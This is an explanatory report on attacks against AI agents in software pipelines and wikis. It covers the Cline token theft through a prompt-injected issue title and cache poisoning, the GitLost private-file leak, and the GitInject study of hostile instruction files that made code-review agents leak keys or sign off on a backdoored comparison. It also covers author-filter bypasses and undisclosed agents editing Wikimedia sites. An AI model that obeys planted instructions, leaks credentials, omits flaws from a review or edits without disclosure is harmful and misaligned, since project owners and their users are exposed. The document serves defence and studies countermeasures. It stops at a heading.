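On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles through residential internet connections and ignored warnings. They blocked it as well. Neither account was hard to spot, but The Wikipedian points out that rules against bot-like editing mostly address speed and volume, and an agent can edit at a human pace. Nobody knows how many agents edit Wikipedia without disclosing that they are agents.

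In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated, without the disclosure and approval that bots need. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. Some were still potentially malicious. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents also kept notes about their tasks in a public tool that the foundation hosts, though the foundation saw no sign that they used the notes to coordinate. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Editing tiers don't help much here, because they protect the content of articles and the agents were trying to use the site's tools.

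### A knowledge base that agents write to

A company might keep its operating procedures in a wiki that employees and agents edit and other agents consult before acting. The most useful thing it could copy from Wikipedia is the separation between saving a change and publishing it. Agents would read only the last accepted version of each page, and their search index would also have to exclude pending edits. With only a few reviewers, the company could easily have delays like Russian Wikipedia's, so it would probably have to reserve review for pages where a false instruction could do serious harm. It should protect those pages from the start, because even the first bad edit may cause that harm.

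Wikipedia's thresholds would be much less useful, because an agent can make 500 edits in an afternoon and its operator can easily wait 30 days. Bot approval is a better model, especially since the company issues the accounts and can use software to restrict each agent to the pages its task requires. Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text makes no sense for a resource that agents are supposed to maintain. But Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, has suggested a role for agents that would suit sensitive pages. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he says that agents could alert human editors to news the editors might otherwise miss, but that he would not let agents edit directly.

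Employees already have accounts, so the company would avoid most of the loss that Hill and Shaw measured. But it would lack Wikipedia's main protection, its very large number of human readers. Semi-protection covers roughly one in 400 of English Wikipedia's 7.1 million articles, and most of the others depend on somebody noticing a mistake after publication. If agents do most of the reading, a false passage may stay for months because no person sees it.

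Even a quick correction may come too late. Most readers who see a vandalised Wikipedia article in the ten minutes before it is fixed recognise the nonsense. But if someone changes a supplier's bank details in the company's wiki for ten minutes, an agent may pay an invoice to the wrong account, and restoring the page does not recover the money. The company would need to record which version of a page each agent read before acting, so that whoever reverts an edit can also find the payments and other actions that relied on it.

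## The Cline release compromise and the privileges of a repository agent

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The theft of the token most likely began with a bug report whose title contained instructions, which another AI agent read and obeyed. The attacker may therefore have needed only a GitHub account and, unlike Jia Tan, may not have had to earn anyone's trust.

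### From an issue title to a publishing token

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude to sort each new issue and write a first reply. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and that the agent could run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

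The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem later that month. Khan, in *Clinejection*, traces how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades the agent to run the attacker's program.
2. The program plants altered files in the build cache, where the project's workflows store downloaded components for reuse.
3. That night, the job that publishes Cline's nightly release, an early test version, loads the altered files and so runs the attacker's code.
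4. The code copies the tokens that the job uses for publishing.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his program every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

The nightly tokens could also be used to publish ordinary releases. Two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and ordinary releases. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline's nightly and ordinary command-line releases shared a package. Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, but that approval was a step in Cline's own release process, which anyone holding the token could bypass.

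### Why read-only access did not contain the agent

The workflow's permissions looked cautious. It could read the repository and write to issues but not push code, and Willison (2026) points out that it lacked the secrets for publishing to npm. These limits did not cover the cache, which any workflow in a repository could then read and write, even if nobody had set up caching for that workflow. The agent's job ran on the default branch, the main line of the project's code, so it shared a cache with the nightly release job.

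In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) recalls building a tool to find workflows that run strangers' code. He counted those with read-only access and no secrets as false positives until he realised that they could poison the cache for more privileged jobs. A workflow like Cline's could not overwrite an existing cache entry. In November 2025, however, GitHub began removing old entries as soon as a cache exceeded its size limit, instead of once a day, so an attacker could force out the legitimate entries and replace them within minutes.

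To judge what an agent can reach, a project therefore has to check both the agent's own permissions and which other jobs will later load anything the agent can write.

Other projects had workflows like Cline's. Wang, Hou and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows that used AI components and confirmed 496 (about 4%) in which an outsider's text could steer the agent or a later step (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). The consequences they counted range from a wrong label on an issue to the execution of commands. Of the 1,033 ready-made components they examined, only 21 had a setting for who may start the agent. They reported 187 previously unknown flaws to maintainers and received 26 responses.

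### An unanswered report and the wrong token

Cline did not respond to its first warning either. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He emailed again on 8 January, sent a message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and emailed once more on 7 February. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials.

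The next day somebody emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. But the exposed npm token still worked, because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong one. They had then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which didn't show the exposed token and listed no active tokens. Cline now tests the old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

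At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. The only functional change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another legitimate open-source agent. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Particle.news is an aggregator, and Rizwan gives no figure for comparison.

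The damage could have been far worse, because the tokens for Cline's editor extensions had been exposed to the same attack and Cline had recently celebrated five million installs. Cline had successfully replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised releases of the extensions.

### What is known about the theft

Cline has confirmed that the npm token was exposed and that a third party used it. How that party got the token is less certain. Rizwan says an attacker could have taken the route through the cache, but does not say that anyone did.

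Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched a known side effect of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache poisoning. He concluded that somebody had apparently poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with that tool, but he could not tell whether the attacker had gained access through the issue-sorting agent.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI investigation tool and public archives of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. An unknown account had opened it with a title that closely followed Khan's test wording, then closed it about five minutes later. The account opened and closed several more over the next three days. Bargury thinks the account's owner had found the method in Khan's test copy, which was public at the time. In a note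 listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan has stressed that he did not overtly test Cline's own repository.

The dates fit together well, and Bargury says he is highly confident in his reconstruction. But the public record does not show the agent following the instructions in that issue or the token leaving the nightly job. Bargury writes that he could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts, although he lists one of them as recovered in his evidence. One person may also have stolen the token and another used it.

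He believes the culprit was a bug hunter making a demonstration. The same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the package it apparently led to did no obvious harm. This is plausible, but a demonstration did not require installing software on strangers' machines. If the thief came in through the agent, the theft almost certainly happened before Khan went public, because Cline removed the agent quickly afterwards.

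### Which remedies would have broken the path

Khan advised Cline to take away the agent's ability to run commands and edit files. Without shell access, the agent could not have followed an injected instruction to alter the cache, and the attack would have stopped there. Cline removed the workflow entirely and says that future automation will have read-only access and no shell. An agent with these limits cannot run a program to reproduce a reported bug, and it can still leak whatever it can read.

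Isolating the cache would have confined the attacker to the issue-sorting job, where the Claude API key would still have been at risk but the publishing tokens would not. Cline no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, which Khan estimates adds a few minutes to each build. In June 2026 GitHub made a similar change for everyone, described in its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Jobs started by events that require no write permission can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it. Opening an issue is such an event, so the rule should cover an agent like Cline's.

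Separate credentials for nightly releases would have limited the damage without preventing the theft. Because of how the registries assign tokens, Cline would have needed a second publisher account and a separate npm package. An attacker could then have reached only the people who install nightly versions. Rizwan does not list this separation among the changes Cline has completed.

Cline adopted short-lived npm publishing credentials, which a specific workflow obtains when it runs. Such a credential stolen in January would have expired long before 17 February, regardless of which credentials Cline deleted. But in the attack Khan describes, the attacker's code runs inside the release job, so it could use a fresh credential immediately.

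According to InfoQ (2026), attackers poisoned a build cache at TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. They extracted a temporary credential from the running job and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* records that the publishing workflow was unchanged and that the releases carried a legitimate identity. Projects that use short-lived credentials therefore also need an isolated cache. They also have to disable their old tokens, according to a warning quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

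A filter on issue text would have been the least dependable of these remedies, because genuine bug reports are full of error messages and installation steps, and the title Khan tested resembled a genuine report. Filters on the agent's output can fail too. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan got credentials past a secret scanner and two other protections in GitHub's Copilot agent.

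Cline could also have let only people with write access start the agent. That would have kept strangers from triggering it, but it would have defeated the agent's purpose, which was to answer new issues automatically. A maintainer could still have started it on a hostile issue without noticing anything wrong.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

In 2026, GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which still lets an agent reply automatically but gives it much less power. A project describes a task in ordinary language, and software compiles the description into a workflow with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the design, which assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

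The agent runs in a sandboxed container and can read the project's data on GitHub but cannot change it. The container holds no secrets. A separate program outside it keeps the language model credential and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A firewall restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact.

To post a comment, the agent has to save it as a proposal. Once the agent has stopped, other software checks whether the workflow permits that type of change and whether the agent has exceeded its quota, for example three pull requests per run. It also scans the text for secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with narrow permissions then applies the changes that pass.

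This arrangement is called privilege separation because the part of the system that reads untrusted text has less power than the part that acts. The hostile title might still have fooled Cline's agent, but the attacker's program would have had to get through the firewall to be downloaded, and the container would have held no publishing token. The agent could have proposed a bad comment, which would have been a much smaller problem.

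Splitting the work into two jobs does not automatically achieve this. Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which one job asks an agent to choose labels for an issue and another applies them. The second job takes its labels from output that a stranger may have influenced. The worst result in this case is probably a misleading label, but if a job ran the agent's output as a command, the attacker could gain all of the job's privileges.

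GitHub's limits on the type and number of changes hold even when the agent's output is hostile. GitHub also documents an AI-based threat check on proposed changes, but this check can miss attacks. Projects can add their own steps to a workflow, but GitHub says these steps need separate review.

Keeping secrets away from a coding agent also makes it harder to give the agent the tools it needs. Compilers, scripts and other software are already installed on the host machine, and installing them again in the container would require access to more internet addresses. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host's files, hides selected folders and lets it write only where its task requires. The hidden folders must then include every place where a secret might be.

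### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, researchers at Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that exposed private files without a stolen credential. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent could comment on the issue and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

In a public repository, the researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and included a question about a file in a private repository. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

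The attack worked without the agent escaping its container or exceeding its permissions. The workflow allowed comments, and a check for passwords and keys would be unlikely to block the text of an ordinary README. The workflow met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and the model's own guardrails were the only remaining defense. Levi got past them by trying variations until one added word changed the response.

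He demonstrated the attack in Noma's test repositories. Rescana, another security company, claims active exploitation in the title of its alert but says that no public indicators of compromise were available, so the alert is poor evidence that criminals have used the flaw.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix. Noma had proposed that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when the article appeared. Ordinary software can stop this particular leak, even if no patch can stop a model from following planted instructions. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises Noma's advice, which includes narrower permissions and limits on what an agent may disclose.

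A stricter version would apply David C's rule and give the agent only the issue author's access. An agent working on a stranger's issue could then read only public repositories. In March, GitHub had already announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of an item's author. The drawback is that the agent could not consult private design notes when answering a public bug report, so a maintainer would have to add any details from them by hand.

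## Eleven attacks on AI code reviewers and the countermeasures tested

Some projects let an agent review each pull request before a maintainer looks at it. The agent reads the proposed change, runs a few commands and posts a comment about any problems. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude in a workflow, and about 3,800 more that used OpenAI's and Google's equivalents. Not all of these workflows review code.

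Isbarov and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to a fully automated AI reviewer, which runs on a stranger's pull request without anyone's approval. Their attacker could open pull requests and comment on issues, but could not push code to the project or read its secrets.

### Testing on real workflows

The test software, also called GitInject, creates a temporary public repository for each run, installs a workflow, submits the attack and lets GitHub run the job as it would for any project. It then checks the result, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers tried 11 attacks, five times each, on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

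The tests used the vendors' published configurations, except that the trigger in Google's workflow was changed so that the job could use the project's secrets even when a stranger had sent the pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning, so the finding that Google's key could be stolen applies only to projects that have accepted the risk.

Earlier benchmarks simulate an agent's tools, which is faster and cheaper than live testing. To find out what simulation misses, Isbarov and colleagues took 69 combinations of attack, model and task that had already been tested on GitHub, where 14 had succeeded, and ran them through three simulators. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successes (71.4%) and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 because they predicted failure every time. Both still matched the live results more often than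 AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because most of the attacks had failed.

The simulators missed attacks that depended on details of a real machine. When a GitHub job downloads a project's code, the standard download step saves a token in the project's local settings, where an agent with a shell can find it. A simulated shell has no token to return, so the simulator records a failed attack even if the model did everything the attacker asked. AgentDojo also raised false alarms because it did not reproduce defenses such as a sandbox that hides credentials or a block on outgoing connections. The sample included only 14 successful attacks, so AgentDojo's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. AgentDojo was also not designed to model GitHub's machines.

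Live testing also ruled out an attack that looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest ideas, proposed planting instructions in a test's error message so that a repair agent would point a release at unreviewed code. The attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account. From a stranger's account, the job never started because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.

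### Instruction files from unmerged pull requests

Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. In 15 of the 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, the attack succeeded against at least one model. Cline's agent, for instance, answered a stranger's issue with a list of the owner's private repositories.

The most important finding concerns instruction files, the rules files that each vendor's agent loads by name. Claude uses CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini uses GEMINI.md. Before the review starts, the workflow downloads the project as it would look with the pull request merged. If an attacker's pull request adds or changes an instruction file, the agent loads the attacker's version and treats it as coming from the project's owner, before anyone has accepted the change that the agent is supposed to help evaluate.

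GitHub usually guards against hostile pull requests by keeping strangers' code away from secrets and powerful permissions. This works less well here because the attacker's file contains ordinary sentences, which the agent acts on with its own permissions.

The researchers sent equivalent instructions through an instruction file and through the text of a pull request to measure how much the delivery route matters. The table below also includes attacks through issues. In these tests, each attack either worked in all five runs against a model or failed in all five.

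| Model | Attacks through pull request or issue text | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

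Six of the nine models refused every attack in pull request or issue text, but seven obeyed the attacks in both instruction files. For example, all three Gemini models revealed the key used to bill Gemini usage when the request was in GEMINI.md, but not when it was in the pull request's description.

Wording does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers had another model paraphrase two of the attacks ten times for each route and tested the paraphrases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in an instruction file worked, and all 20 in the pull request's text failed.

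Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the tests, obeyed both files. With only two file attacks per model, Isbarov and colleagues decline to call this a trend, and they cannot say whether Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted because of their capability, their training or the prompts around them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a Claude-based reviewer also resisted a real attack in late February 2026, when an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to steer it through a doctored configuration file and Claude noticed and refused.

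Five runs are also too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that fails in all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeds in all five could have a rate as low as 57%. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail in all five runs 59% of the time.

Two of the attacks on Claude also worked outside GitHub. Placed in an instruction file, they worked in every run on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked in every run when the attack was placed in the pull request's text, a method that had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent did not separate that text from the owner's instructions, but they did not check.

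### The backdoored module

In one attack, which needs no stolen credential or shell command, the pull request adds a module that protects a website against forged requests. Such modules put a secret value in each form the site sends out and accept a submission only if it returns the right value. Checking the submitted value should take the same time however wrong it is, because an ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character. Someone who can measure the delay precisely enough could then work out the secret piece by piece.

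The module in the test used an ordinary comparison that a code comment falsely described as constant-time. The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for reviewers to leave comparisons in security code alone, on the grounds that a separate security team handled them. Claude wrote that the module handled the comparison appropriately, and raised only problems unrelated to security. Claude found the flaw when it reviewed the module without the instruction file.

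This attack is harder to detect than one that steals a token. A request to print a token looks strange in any project's instructions, but teams normally divide review work, and a real CLAUDE.md might well contain a rule about it. The logs also show nothing unusual, because the agent runs its normal commands and posts a tidy review that fails to mention one line.

### Stopping nine attacks

Isbarov and colleagues then tested countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They measured utility with five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation. The following table shows how many scenarios succeeded with each countermeasure. "Misleading review" means that the agent failed to report a planted flaw.

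| Countermeasure | Utility | Attack success | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Do not save the token after downloading the code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, inflated bills |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, inflated bills |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and a misleading review through pull request text, inflated bills |
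| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge the change |
| Token setting, tool restriction and Markdown removal together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A misleading review through pull request text, inflated bills |
| All of those plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |

The token setting is a one-line change that had no downside in these tests, so projects have little reason to leave it out. It keeps the token off the disk, where the agent could find it. It does not protect the Gemini key, which was never stored on disk. The attack recovered that key from the memory of the program running the agent.

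Restricting the agent's tools also stopped that theft, which required shell commands, but it broke the one legitimate task that needed a shell. Removing the shell also does not protect every secret. Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw that let the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action reach sensitive files on the machine running the job.

Neither measure helped the reviewer in the module example. The attack depends on the agent leaving something out of its comment, which an agent can do even without tools.

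Removing Markdown files before the review stopped every attack that used an instruction file, but it also deletes the project's real guidance and any documentation the reviewer should check. It works only against attacks that rely on Markdown. Gemini can load custom commands from another file format, and Claude Code Action supports tools written in two programming languages, though Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes. Vendors decide which files their agents trust, and the list grew during the study, so a project that lists the dangerous files today may miss one after the next update.

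A better version of this defence would load instructions from the project's main branch, where a maintainer has already accepted them, and ignore any changes in the pull request. Anthropic has done something similar for part of its configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Claude Code Action used to load tool settings from the pull request's own branch, which let an attacker run programs on the machine and steal secrets. The fixed version restores those settings from the branch that the pull request would change. (Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* lists the fixed version as 1.0.78 and OSV lists it as 1.0.74, so the later one is the safer choice.) Doing the same for every instruction file would keep the project's guidance available. The reviewer would apply the old guidance to a pull request that legitimately updates it, which seems a minor drawback.

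Anthropic sets a different trust boundary for developers who run Claude Code on their own computers. In a reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, the company writes that a developer who trusts a folder also trusts configuration later added to it, including from other branches. That is defensible when a person chooses which branch to open, but an automated reviewer opens any branch that strangers submit.

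An attacker can inflate the owner's bill by opening a pull request with a very long description that asks for a very long answer. The agent does nothing forbidden by answering, and even Claude Opus 4.7 complied. In the tests, each pull request cost the owner about $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused, so 100 of them would cost between $32 and $111. This is more of a nuisance than a danger, and GitHub's cap on open pull requests should slow it down.

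The author filter starts the agent only for people on a trusted list. It stopped all nine attacks because each came from someone not on the list. This result depends much more on the choice of attacks than on the statistical uncertainty from five runs, since the model never sees the attacker's text. A harmful instruction file merged before the filter was in place would still work, and so would one from a hijacked account or from a patient attacker like Jia Tan. The filter also denies automated review to honest strangers, whose code is the least familiar to maintainers.

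Limiting an agent to advice is useful because the agent cannot merge a bad change itself, but all nine attacks still reached their original goals. A person makes the final decision after reading a review that the attacker influenced.

### Attacks through titles and comments

Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" attacks, published in April 2026, show that the refusals in GitInject are not enough reason to consider pull request text fairly safe, even with recent models. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University took over agents from three companies with text that any GitHub user could post. A pull request title was enough to make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands and publish credentials as if they were a security finding. Comments on an issue got Google's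 agent to reveal its full key. GitHub's Copilot agent obeyed instructions in a hidden comment, but only after someone on the project assigned the issue to it.

These results don't contradict GitInject. It tested a different Anthropic workflow with different wording, and a model that resists four particular attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and paid $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 while calling the problem a known limitation of the design. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added more warnings to the model's instructions and Anthropic's blocked a single tool. Both fixes left the agents with more tools than a review requires. Guan believes the method still works in principle, but this is an informed guess because he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

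Anthropic warns in the instructions for its *claude-code-security-review* that the component is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. The restriction to trusted pull requests is awkward for a security reviewer, since untrusted ones need a security review most.

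Models can fail to recognize some secrets. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* explains that workflows often log in to a cloud service and leave the credentials in an ordinary file on the machine. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, wrote an issue that looked like routine record-keeping and asked Gemini to make an inventory that covered such a file. Gemini refused to create the new issue they had requested but printed the file's contents in the public log.

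### How author filters fail

An author filter can be bypassed if it identifies authors unreliably. By default, Claude Code Action runs only for users with write access to the repository, but the security researcher RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that its check also let through every GitHub App (any automated account registered with GitHub). The check recognised these accounts by the ending of their names and did not look up their permissions.

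Anyone can register an App, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in any public project. The filter would then treat that stranger as trusted, apparently because the programmers had assumed that an App acts on a project only if an administrator has installed it there. Only one of the component's two modes also checked for a human user.

By default, the component could change a project's code and workflows. Anthropic also used it in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component and reached every project that installed the new version, much as the attack on Cline reached its users. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this exact route. He reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

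RyotaK also found that the filter was switched off in an example workflow that Anthropic had published for other projects to copy. This was deliberate, since the workflow sorted new issues, as Cline's did. But an attacker could trick its agent into revealing a token that allowed changes to existing issues. The attacker could then wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help with an issue through a second workflow, and rewrite the issue before Claude read it. The second workflow's filter was switched on, but it would check the trusted user's name, and Claude would then read the attacker's text.

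Anthropic responded by ignoring issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. That fix depends on knowing when the authorised event happened, and the security company CodeAnt AI later found a mistake in how the component determined that time. When a maintainer started Claude by adding a label to an issue, the component checked the maintainer's permission but took the time from the most recent use of that label, even if someone else had added it. Text added after the permission check could then get into the job.

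Wiz found related errors in projects that had chosen to let certain bots start the agent. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's components recognized trusted bots by name, so an attacker could register a trusted bot's name if it was still available on GitHub. An attacker could also make Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's components, appear as the author of somebody else's pull request. OpenAI removed Dependabot from its trusted accounts and added a more precise setting, while Anthropic clarified its documentation.

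Wiz lists five popular components that have no author filter and leave the check to whoever writes the workflow, including Google's Gemini component and Anthropic's security reviewer. A project that uses one of them has to add its own filter, preferably based on the account's GitHub permissions rather than its name. It also has to make sure that the text the agent reads is what the trusted person wrote or approved.

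Author filters can still be useful, since these flaws are ordinary programming errors that vendors can fix. But the 0 of 9 result in GitInject applies only to a filter that works correctly, and RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's wider permission system.

### Whether human reviewers can fill the gap

GitHub can make every workflow run from an outside contributor wait for a maintainer's approval. All the attacks fail if the maintainer refuses, because the agent never starts, but an approved run leaves the agent as exposed as before. Approval helps only if someone carefully reviews the pull request first, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save.

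People may not have time for that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and people or tools had labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

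The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get a human approval with no comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while giving twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers were probably running out of time, although an approval without a comment can also follow careful reading.

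He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes but provide little evidence about attacks, because developers would not undo a backdoor they had not noticed. The results also come from a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its pull requests came from employees. An open-source project might review a stranger's code more carefully, or might have even fewer people to review it.

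Evidence from open projects points in a similar direction but is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research repositories on GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. There was still less human review where there were more signs of automation. In another set of projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. That could reflect less scrutiny or easier changes.

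Some companies have decided to stop using human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others in the same debate would keep people for selected concerns, which seems much better for a project that accepts code from strangers. Isbarov's results suggest starting with pull requests that change an agent's instructions or configuration. Ordinary software can recognise these pull requests and hold them until a maintainer has read the instruction or configuration files. Most pull requests change neither, so the extra work should be small.

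In the module example, the maintainer would see an unexpected CLAUDE.md telling reviewers to ignore comparisons in security code, sent by the same stranger whose code adds such comparisons. That file is far easier to spot than the faulty comparison. But the maintainer's screen would have to show invisible characters, because earlier researchers cited in GitInject have used them to hide instructions in such files from human reviewers.

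## The Microsoft agent-framework compromise and controls on package registries

Reviewing every pull request does not cover the packages that a project downloads from a registry. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two credential-stealing versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Both were on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages, under the real package name and from the real publisher's account, so a developer who checked the name and account would have found nothing wrong.

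### Two releases in 33 minutes

Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, puts the first upload at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes, blocking downloads. The second version appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

The malicious code ran every time Python started on a machine with either version installed, even if nobody used the toolkit. The toolkit kept working because both versions loaded Microsoft's genuine core package. In the background, the malicious code collected stored passwords and tokens and asked cloud services to issue new ones. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* says nobody has confirmed that any service did. If one did, replacing every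 stored password would not cancel the new token.

Nobody has established how the attacker could publish as Microsoft. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* blames unauthorised access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. But The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) calls the route unclear, and KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* noted on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained it. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it investigated. The toolkit's repository was still closed at the end of November, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, and Microsoft was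 telling anyone who had installed the bad versions to rebuild their environments and replace every credential.

Six months earlier, on 19 May, an attacker had used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft Python package. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no break-in at the project's repository, since the attacker had built the packages elsewhere and uploaded them directly. In June, StepSecurity traced a further attack to the same contributor's account. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* cites a security advisory that does not link the November attack to any known campaign, though it might look like a continuation of the earlier ones.

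### How many downloads

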